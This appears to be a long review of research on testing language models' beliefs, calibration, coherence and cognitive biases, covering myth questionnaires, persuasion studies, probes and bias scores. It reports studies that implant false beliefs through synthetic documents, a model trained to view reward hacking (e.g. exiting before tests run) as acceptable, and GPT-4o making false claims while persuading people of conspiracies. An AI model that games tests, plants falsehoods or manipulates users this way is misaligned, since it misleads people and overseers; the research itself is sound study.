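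Models tended to accept more myths when the user's message began with "I truly believe". The researchers also had a model write a passage defending each myth and then supplied it as reference material. With these passages, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. When the passage argued against the myth, three models rejected all 50 and GPT-4o accepted 8%. The models could therefore refute many myths that they had accepted when asked plainly.

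Every statement on the list is false, so a program that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. Some items are also loosely worded, and a careful person might agree that "dreams hold symbolic meaning" on one reading but not on another. Each of the 50 items is worth two percentage points, so when a retrieved web page raised Gemini's score from 8% to 10%, the difference was one myth.

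In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked more than 25 versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. They ran the tests between October 2025 and February 2026. One statement was the claim being tested, and the other two were controls. The test claim starts from accepted ideas about natural selection among relatives and concludes that ethnic groups have genetic interests which migration damages. Mainstream biologists reject this, since people within an ethnic group differ genetically about as much as people from different groups. The controls were a standard statement about evolution, which every model rated at 95 or more on average, and the discredited theory that organisms directly pass on traits they acquire during life, which none rated above 5. In November 2025, most versions gave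 the ethnic claim between 15 and 45, but Grok 4.1 Fast gave it 75. The control ratings make it unlikely that Grok 4.1 Fast rates everything highly or lacks basic knowledge of evolution.

The same model's answers could also differ greatly between its API and its website. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still rated the claim 75 through the API, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs. Gemini 3 Pro rated it 15 through the API and about 36 on the website. Website chatbots run with hidden instructions and filters, which companies can change without notice. Anyone testing the effect of training data therefore needs fixed weights and settings, or they may attribute to the data an effect caused by a change in the instructions.

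### Questionnaires from psychology

Questionnaires test a belief with many items, so one badly worded statement matters less. In an early use of this method, Sundaram and Alwar gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini a 36-item inventory of popular unwarranted beliefs, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and asked each item once. Their table lists a 5 for GPT-4 on nearly every item, including both the claim that a medium can contact the dead and the claim that dead relatives cannot communicate with us. If 5 meant strong agreement, as it does on the questionnaire, GPT-4 did worse than people on many items (people averaged 2.08 on mediums). That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the models did better than the average person. The inventory includes some statements that affirm unwarranted beliefs and others that deny them, which exposes a model that agrees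 with whatever it reads. When the researchers repeated the test in Spanish, ChatGPT tended to choose the noncommittal 3.

*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) tested four open-weight models for a general conspiratorial outlook: Gemma 3 27B, a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B. The test combined the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, the Conspiracy Mentality Scale, the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire and the Conspiracy Belief Scale into 126 items, with answers from 1 to 5. The models averaged 3.8 on items about the truth being hidden from the public, 3.4 on items about there being no coincidences, and 2.2 on items about UFOs and aliens. They were neutral or disagreed on secret powerful groups and on mistrust of science. Qwen3 was the most sceptical, and the Gemma without safeguards agreed with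 the items more than the other models did.

An average of 3.8 on hidden truth is weak evidence of unwarranted belief. One of the hidden truth items states that many important things happen in the world without the public ever hearing of them, which is reasonable to believe. The models averaged 3.9 on it, and people in an earlier study averaged 4.1 after rescaling. The models' average of 3.8 on another item, which states that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities, is more worrying. People averaged 2.9 on it. Corso and colleagues speculate that developers focus more on training models to reject specific theories than on general suspicion.

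These scores may not describe the models' own beliefs. The paper describes its method as asking a model to predict how a person would respond, so the scores may partly reflect what the models have learned about people who take surveys. The scores were also easy to change. When the prompt listed some conspiracy beliefs for the model to adopt, its average on the conspiracy items rose above 4.5. It also agreed slightly more with items about open-minded thinking, although people who believe in conspiracies tend to score lower on those. A scale that works well for people may therefore measure something else in a model.

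Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. The models answered a 300-item questionnaire about habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour. The self-descriptions and the ratings were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.09. Wordiness was the only trait with an appreciable correlation, at 0.40. This result casts less doubt on questions about a subject such as homeopathy, because the model's answer is a claim about homeopathy and not about itself. It casts more doubt on items about conduct, such as "I try not to walk under a ladder" in Sundaram and Alwar's inventory, which makes little sense for a model anyway.

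*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) examines another weakness, which is that the wording of an item often reveals what it measures. A model that has learned to reject famous conspiracy theories might recognise items about them and give the approved answer, even if its other judgments haven't changed.

Agreement scores can also hide a double standard. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how people and six models judge religious and scientific claims. When the researchers described the mechanism behind a belief as "a mystery", people became less confident in both kinds of claim. The models became less confident in the scientific claims, but their confidence in the religious ones hardly changed. A single score for each claim would not have revealed this difference, which appeared only when the researchers made the same change to both kinds.

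### Tasks in which the belief matters

A model can reject a claim when asked about it and still rely on it in its work. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven AI research agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, each with supposed evidence, and had them carry out a project from experiments to written report. The highest resistance score was only 27.4%. The agents had the most trouble with claims that closely resembled real science.

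But an agent can write a persuasive report on a false claim without believing it, since it may just be doing what it was told. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was told to persuade people of conspiracy theories they were unsure about. It tried to do so in 97% of conversations (OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 almost always refused), and an automated fact-checker rated 22.8% of its relevant factual claims as false. In a later study, GPT-4o was told to persuade people using only accurate arguments, and the proportion fell to 5.9%. The model must have been able to recognise many of its false claims, so making them was poor evidence that it believed them. A task gives better evidence of belief when the instructions neither mention the false claim nor reward the model for supporting it.

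### Sustained persuasion

A model that gives a correct answer but abandons it after a few bad arguments is not very reliable. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) measured how often this happens, using yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. Each model received up to four rounds of messages arguing for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, or appeals to credibility or emotion. After each round, the researchers asked the original question again and left this check out of the conversation, because a model's reply to a persuasive message can differ from the answer it would now give.

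The table gives the percentage of all questions on which a model first gave the correct answer but abandoned it within four rounds, averaged over the four kinds of appeal.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.3% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.7% | 98.5% |

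Larger models were not reliably more resistant. On a third set of questions, about whether social media posts were hateful, the larger Qwen model gave way in 80% of cases and the smaller one in 39%. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer made models less resistant in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, although stating an opinion repeatedly tends to strengthen it in people. None of the six models was a leading one even when the study appeared, so these percentages are not good estimates for current chatbots.

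Deference can easily look like a lack of knowledge in these tests. In a follow-up on questions where models had proved vulnerable, an instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised the share of questions on which GPT-4o-mini did so from 60% to 95%. The instruction did not tell the model which answers were correct, so the model must still have known them in most cases.

The measure also has a fault similar to that of the list of 50 myths. It counts only moves away from correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would get the best score. A better test would also present sound arguments against the model's wrong answers and give credit for changing them.

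### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combine several of these methods. They define belief depth as the degree to which a claim that researchers have put into a model behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. It has three parts:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning, even when nobody mentions it.
- Robustness: the claim survives the model's own scrutiny and direct challenges.
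- Internal representation: the network represents the claim in the way it represents true statements.

Researchers tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many AI-written documents that treat the claim as true. They compared this with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing selected weights directly.

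One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model applied this claim broadly, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the true temperature or the false one. Models that had learned the claim from documents or had only read it in the prompt usually gave answers that fitted the false temperature, while directly edited models mostly did not.

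To test how robust the beliefs were, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned beliefs that came from the prompt but mostly kept those that came from documents, except when the claim was wildly implausible. Longer reasoning did not help correct the beliefs either. In a test with Qwen3 32B, which reasons before it answers, the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

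For the third part, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state. A standard probe relies on the boundary between ordinary true and false statements described earlier. When applied to the trained models, it usually classified the false claim as true and the fact that claim had replaced as false. For a harder test, the researchers used 20 false claims and 20 true ones that they had put into a smaller model in the same way, along with 20 facts that they had left alone. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Since some of the true claims also came from synthetic documents, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which claims came from such documents.

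| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Harder probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all |
| Event the training data cover | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Detected |
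| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

A probe might detect a false claim even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have used traces of this. A model can also hold a false belief only partly. For example, the model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

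The scores also need to be compared with the model's scores before the researchers' further training. Even then, Llama often favoured the false version of events that happened after its training data ended, because the researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, that seemed more likely not to have happened. Tests that use evidence from outside the model need a similar comparison. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, models trained on a false claim often gave it up. But a model without this training also tended to accept falsehoods from the same simulated search, so giving up a claim after reading a web page is weak evidence that the belief was shallow.

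### Passing the tests without the belief

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that common belief tests cannot distinguish belief from role-play. Its author told Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been trained on the false belief, to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on all four measures from an earlier study of synthetic documents, including two multiple-choice tests, and still scored nearly 100% after a warning that it had been trained on something false. The author accepts that this matters little for ordinary models, since nobody has asked them to pretend, but worries that training on strange documents might teach a model to play along, which the tests would count as a successfully instilled belief.

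The post suggests testing claims that would be dangerous to act on, because a model that is only pretending should then stop. Its trial used the claim that bleach makes a good sports drink. The pretending model endorsed drinking bleach in about 20% of answers, and the model trained on documents did so even less, so the trial could not separate the two. That training run may have failed to implant the belief. Slocum and colleagues made a similar comparison with more training documents. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model largely dropped subtle technical errors and invented events dated before its training cutoff, while the model trained on documents was much more likely to keep them. Training on documents therefore seems to do more than teach role-play, at least for plausible claims.

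Another way to test a belief is to train the model further and see whether the belief affects what it learns. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented "reward hacking" as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting faults in a test, for example by making a program exit before the test runs. The model expressed the new view in direct answers, related tasks and debates, and it approved more of its own cheating. The researchers then gave it coding problems that rewarded cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to behave badly in unrelated situations. If the model had come to see cheating as harmless, learning to cheat should not have had this effect.

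It did, and the effect was stronger than without the documents. On a scale of misbehaviour from 0 to 1, models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, and models that learned to cheat without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. Simply telling a model during this training that cheating was acceptable kept its score close to that of models that never cheated. In another experiment, documents linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it, and those views did appear after training. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. This is a bad sign for correcting beliefs that are common in pretraining text, which have to be overridden. But the belief that the documents failed to override was about what is acceptable, and correcting a factual belief might work differently.

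### A fair test of a correction

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 documents that refute pseudoscience, and the model then rejects more pseudoscientific claims. Any 50,000 carefully written documents could have had this effect by making the model more formal or more inclined to say no. The developer therefore needs a matched control, a second model trained in the same way on the same number of documents, with the same length, style, subjects and writer, but without the refutations. The effect of the refutations is the difference between the two models, ideally averaged over several training runs.

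Published comparisons are often less tightly controlled than this. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, another LessWrong post, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on three other datasets of varying truthfulness. Each dataset had 80,000 examples, but the datasets had only roughly the same amount of text, and datasets from different sources differ in more than truthfulness. Such a comparison can reveal large trends, but it can't establish that truthfulness caused them.

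The developer should also leave some beliefs out of the training documents. If the documents cover homeopathy and astrology, the test should include reworded claims about both, as well as claims about a related subject such as crystal healing and a distant one such as invented history. A model that improves only on homeopathy and astrology has learned specific corrections. If it also improves on the other subjects, it may have learned something about weighing evidence, or it may just have become more sceptical.

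To tell these apart, the test has to include surprising truths, such as the facts that US health officials secretly withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades and that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers. The truths should resemble the falsehoods in subject and tone, so that the model cannot sort them by style. The syphilis case could be paired with the claim that the US government faked the moon landings, and the bacterium with the myth that stress is the main cause of ulcers.

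Suppose the test has 100 falsehoods and 100 surprising truths, with these results:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods rejected | 80% | 95% |
| Surprising truths accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two rows, which is (80 + 90) / 2 = 85% before and (95 + 75) / 2 = 85% after. A questionnaire containing only falsehoods would show a 15-point improvement, but the model now also wrongly rejects 25 truths, up from 10, which cancels the gain. A model that rejected everything would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

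Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how many of the claims people ask about are false. The model's overall accuracy rises from 81% to 93% if nine in ten are false, but falls from 89% to 77% if nine in ten are true. A developer could want the change for a tool that screens suspicious messages, but it would make a model for historians or doctors worse at recognising real scandals and unexpected findings.

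Yes-or-no answers also depend on both how well a model separates truths from falsehoods and how much support it requires before it says yes. Asking for a probability helps to distinguish the two. Researchers can compare each true statement with each false one and count how often the model gives the true one the higher probability. This figure stays the same if the model lowers all its probabilities without changing their order, so a rise in it is a sign that the model separates truths from falsehoods better.

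### When the test is in the training data

All of this holds only if the model has not already seen the test. The main questionnaires are public, the 50 myths come from a popular book that refutes them one by one, and most developers do not reveal what they train on. Koopman and Zuccon could not tell whether their models rejected the myths because the training text contained so many refutations. Correcting the training data makes the problem worse, because a language model asked to write about common misconceptions is likely to produce the famous ones, which are also on the tests. The developer can then leak the test into the training data without copying a question.

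Developers could search a training corpus for paraphrased test items, which a search for identical sentences would miss, by comparing both spelling and numerical representations of meaning. Corso and colleagues used both comparisons to find duplicate items when they merged four questionnaires. Slocum and colleagues took a simpler precaution when they tested whether a model resists synthetic documents after being trained on a blog post about the technique. Before that training, they removed the post's references to the claims in their test.

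Even a thorough search cannot cover pretraining data that a developer keeps secret. A safer test uses new items, written after the training data are final and kept private, and compares scores on them with scores on published items of similar difficulty. If a correction raises the score on the 50 famous myths much more than on 50 new ones, the model has probably learned those particular myths. Once researchers publish the new items, however, the next web corpus may contain them along with their answers.

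## Testing calibration, coherence and cognitive bias

A model can reject every myth on a questionnaire and still make poor judgments. For example, a model that knows the medical facts about kidney disease may express 95% confidence in diagnoses that are right only 70% of the time. It may put the chance that a patient has the disease at 70% and, in another conversation, put the chance that the same patient does not have it at 45%. Its estimate may also rise because the question mentions an irrelevant large number. A model can make all of these errors without holding a false belief about kidneys, so a test made up of false claims would miss them.

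### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, which average 10.

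The Brier score measures the quality of individual forecasts. It is the average squared distance between the probability a forecaster gave, *f*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Here it is for three forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains tomorrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
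| The home team wins | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The strike ends this week | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. A forecaster who said 50% every time would get 0.25. Most of the penalty comes from the football match, even though 60% may have been a sensible forecast. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs hundreds of events.

Exaggerating a probability raises the expected penalty under this rule. If an event has a true probability *p*, the expected penalty for saying *f* is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. The penalty used in pretraining has the same property, but it is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often words occur in a corpus, rather than how often events occur in the world.

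Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

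*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows program, reports Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.20 to 0.27 for eight models that forecast events. A crowd of people scored 0.15. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the worst model. When only the general instructions changed, the models' average score ranged from 0.215 to 0.235. Instructions that improved forecasting did not tend to improve the models' accuracy in reviewing academic papers, which suggests that a good score in one field is a poor guide to performance in another.

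### Guessing and abstaining

A yes-or-no forecaster who knows nothing can say 50%. For an open question, such as the year a treaty was signed, the equivalent is to decline to answer. Whether declining is worthwhile depends on the marking. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess can never lower the score, and a developer who trains models to do well on such tests will encourage guessing. If a wrong answer costs one point and a right one gains one, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so it pays only when *p* is above one half. More generally, if an error costs *c* times what a correct answer gains, the model should answer only when

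p > c / (1 + c)

For a question about a drug dose, where an error might be nine times as bad as a correct answer is good, the threshold is 90%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the one-point rule in a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health, law and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were then more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

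wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This measures how readily a model guesses. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the rate of guessing rather than admitting ignorance was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. Google's models guessed far less, although the rate rose from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for its successor, Carbon. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) also notes this increase. Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort, so more reasoning did not reduce its guessing.

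These percentages are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the benchmark, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), so it answered about 12% wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it failed to answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% but be useless, and LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of correct answers. It also ignores stated confidence, so a wrong answer offered as a guess counts the same as one stated with certainty.

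Comparisons over time also need care. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the firm removed benchmark questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% does not establish that OpenAI's models became more likely to guess. There is little sign that models had memorised the test, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

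### Probabilities that permit a sure loss

The model that gave a patient a 70% chance of having kidney disease and a 45% chance of not having it assigned probabilities that sum to 1.15. If it bet at those probabilities, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient has the disease, and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient does not. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the model would spend $1.15 to receive $1 and lose 15 cents whatever the diagnosis. If the probabilities had summed to 0.85, someone could have bought both tickets from the model for 85 cents and collected $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

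Few chatbots place bets, but incoherent probabilities cause the same problem in other decisions. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose chance of disease is at least 60% and discharges those whose chance of being healthy is above 40%. With coherent probabilities, every patient falls under exactly one rule. This patient falls under both, so whether the clinic treats or discharges them depends on whether a doctor asked the chatbot for the chance of disease or the chance of being healthy.

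Subtracting half the excess over 1 from each number gives 0.625 and 0.375. By the squared measure of inaccuracy in Joyce's argument, this lowers the penalty whether or not the patient has the disease. The more obvious repair, dividing both numbers by 1.15, gives 0.61 and 0.39, which raises the penalty from 0.29 to 0.31 if the patient has the disease.

Researchers can test other rules in the same way. The probability that a patient has both kidney disease and diabetes must not exceed the probability of kidney disease alone. The probabilities of kidney disease with diabetes and without it must add up to the probability of kidney disease. A model should also give the same answer when a question is reworded. These tests don't require an answer key, so they are useful for questions that nobody can yet settle.

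The lack of an answer key is also their main weakness. A model that is 99% sure the Earth is flat and 1% sure it is not passes the test of claim and denial. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports some evidence that consistency and quality are nevertheless correlated. It uses a measure from Wen and colleagues (2025), in which a separate model tries to predict each of a model's answers from its answers to other questions. Models with more predictable answers tended to rank higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The post found that question type, length and style did not explain the correlation. But users vote for answers they like, so a high rank is only loosely related to truth.

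### Beliefs that change in a predictable direction

Coherence also applies over time. Anyone who expects to be more convinced of something tomorrow, whatever the evidence turns out to be, should be more convinced of it today. If P is the present probability and P′ is the probability after the next piece of evidence, the requirement is

E[P′] = P

where E stands for the average over everything the evidence might be, weighted by how likely each result is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

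Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease, and a test comes back positive for 80% of people who have it and 10% of those who do not. The chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A positive result should raise the probability of disease to 0.24/0.31, or 77%, and a negative one should lower it to 0.06/0.69, or 9%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.69 × 0.09, which is 0.30 again. The doctor can expect the test to change their estimate a good deal, but cannot know in advance whether it will rise or fall.

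*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes how He and colleagues (2025) tested language models against this requirement. Researchers record a model's probability for each of many claims before and after it reasons, then check whether the starting probability predicts the change, which it should not. If claims that start at 80% end at 86% on average, and claims that start at 20% end at 14%, the model's reasoning is strengthening whatever view it began with, which is confirmation bias. Across those two groups, the change rises by 0.12 as the starting probability rises by 0.6, and the resulting slope of 0.2 is the measure of the bias. According to the post, a larger bias was associated with worse forecasts of events and worse reviews of academic papers. The test is particularly important for models that reason at length, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probabilities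 can vary a good deal with the reasoning it has just produced.

A model can pass by never changing its probabilities, so this measure, too, doesn't show accuracy by itself. Random variation in the starting probabilities can also hide the drift towards greater certainty. If a model happens to give 80% when it usually gives 70%, its next answer will tend to fall back towards 70%, which offsets that drift. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for the starting probability several times and averaging the answers.

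### Measuring a cognitive bias

Tests for cognitive bias compare a model's answers to two versions of a question. The control version describes a situation and asks for a decision. The treatment version adds irrelevant information, such as an arbitrary number. Any systematic difference between the answers is an effect of the addition.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns the difference into a score. The model picks one of *n* numbered options, and researchers ask each version several times. With μ_C and μ_T as the average option chosen in the control and treatment versions, the score is

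s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where *k* is 1 if the human bias would push answers up the scale and −1 if it would push them down. Dividing by n − 1, the length of the scale, keeps the score between −1 and 1.

Suppose a manager asks what share of employees will accept a new schedule, with 11 options from 0% to 100%. In the control version, the model's average choice is option 5.0. In the treatment version, the manager first asks whether the share is above or below 90%, and the average rises to 6.6. Anchoring is people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, so *k* is 1 and the score is (6.6 − 5.0)/10 = 0.16. If the manager had mentioned 10% instead and the average had fallen to 3.4, *k* would be −1 and the score would again be 0.16.

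A negative score means the model moved in the opposite direction from people, which is also a fault if the addition is really irrelevant. Averaging the scores would hide this fault, because 0.2 on one question and −0.2 on another average to zero. Kraishan therefore also reports the magnitude |s|, which ignores the sign. Chance differences between two sets of answers never cancel in |s|, so even an unbiased model will score a little above zero if its answers vary.

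### Longer reasoning and bias

Many current models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Psychologists often attribute human biases to quick, intuitive thinking that slower thought can correct. If that applied to language models, letting them reason longer would reduce bias, and developers could fix it without changing the training data.

Kraishan tested this with 30 short decision scenarios, five for each of six biases, from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The seven models came from four developers. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were each tested in two versions, one built or set to reason and the other not. GPT-5.1 was compared with itself with reasoning switched off. Where reasoning could be turned off, the reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Kraishan ran each combination ten times, for 12,350 calls in all.

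The limits did not reliably control how many tokens the models produced. Claude averaged 437 to 620 tokens at the three higher limits and never came near the largest. GPT-5.1 produced about 117 at all three. The DeepSeek and Qwen models did not follow the limits and produced over a thousand tokens even when told to produce none. Kraishan therefore analysed how many tokens each model had actually used.

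Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their magnitude scores were higher in all four families, by an average of 0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). Because the interval includes zero, the study does not establish that reasoning makes models more biased. Any benefit on questions like these is probably small, since the interval allows a reduction of only about 0.01 and scores were typically between 0.24 and 0.30. Within each model, bias did not reliably fall as the number of reasoning tokens rose. It rose slightly for GPT-5.1, but that model effectively had only two settings, no reasoning and a little reasoning.

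The direction of the biases was more surprising. Only anchoring moved answers the way it moves people's.

| Bias | What it does to people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Pulls estimates towards a number they have just seen | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | Changes choices when the same outcome appears as a gain or a loss | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalation of commitment | Keeps them investing in a failing plan | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
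| Confirmation | Favours evidence for what they already think | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Loss aversion | Weighs losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Availability | Makes easily recalled events seem more likely | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

Framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion had negative averages in all seven models. But seven models' answers to the same five questions are not 35 independent pieces of evidence about a bias, because an oddly written question can affect every model alike. When Kraishan treated the five questions as the sample and corrected for testing six biases, only anchoring and the reversal of framing were statistically significant. Escalation and confirmation were not, although their intervals in the table exclude zero.

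Kraishan also told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). This is too little evidence to recommend the instruction, and even if the effect is real, most of the bias would remain.

None of the seven models is among the leaders of late 2026, and average reasoning never exceeded about 3,400 tokens for any question and setting. Models that reason for much longer could behave differently. Within the range tested, though, the study does not support the idea that developers can rely on extra reasoning to remove biases that remain after training.

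### Other measurements of bias

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested far more models and questions. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases, filled in the specifics of each scenario in 25 ways, and posed each resulting question at five levels of detail. They collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The share also varied greatly from one bias to another. For example, Gemma-2-27b gave almost no biased answers in tests of confirmation bias but gave them 59% of the time in tests of framing.

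More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. Across models, the share of answers showing availability bias fell from 28% with the barest prompts to 13% with detailed ones. But the share showing overattribution, the tendency to blame someone's character for what their circumstances explain, rose from 33% to 48% when the prompt listed the steps of the task. Telling users to "give more context" would therefore reduce one bias and increase another.

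Their results favor reasoning more than Kraishan's do. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave biased answers 20% of the time, compared with 31% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. The largest improvement was on framing. But the two models also had different training, so reasoning itself may not have caused the gap. Kraishan's comparisons for Claude and GPT-5.1 used the same weights with reasoning on and off, which makes them better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

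Knipper and colleagues also scored bias differently. They counted how often a model chose the answer they had labelled as biased, rather than measuring the shift from its answer to a control version. Answers that were irrelevant or wrong in the opposite direction therefore counted as resistance to bias. A model with a reversed framing effect, as in Kraishan's study, could score well on framing. Their software also inferred the chosen option from free text by looking for mentions of each option and for positive or negative words nearby, which must have introduced some errors.

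Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used paired versions to test whether the same remedy works for different biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. All three models were very sensitive to the order of options in opinion questions, choosing the first option 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. An instruction to disregard such influences greatly reduced this order effect. A similar instruction made performance about 4 points worse on judgments involving anchors, base rates and money already spent. These judgment questions came from the same benchmark as Kraishan's, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

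They then looked for the biases inside the networks of Llama and Qwen. They added a note to each question, either encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut or warning against it, and trained a probe on the model's internal state to tell the two conditions apart. The probe was right about 98% of the time. An earlier probe had done even better, but it had only learned to detect whether the prompt contained an instruction. The improved design gave both conditions a note of the same form, but one note stated that past examples were reliable and the other that they were not, so the probe may have detected what the note said rather than any bias in the model's judgment.

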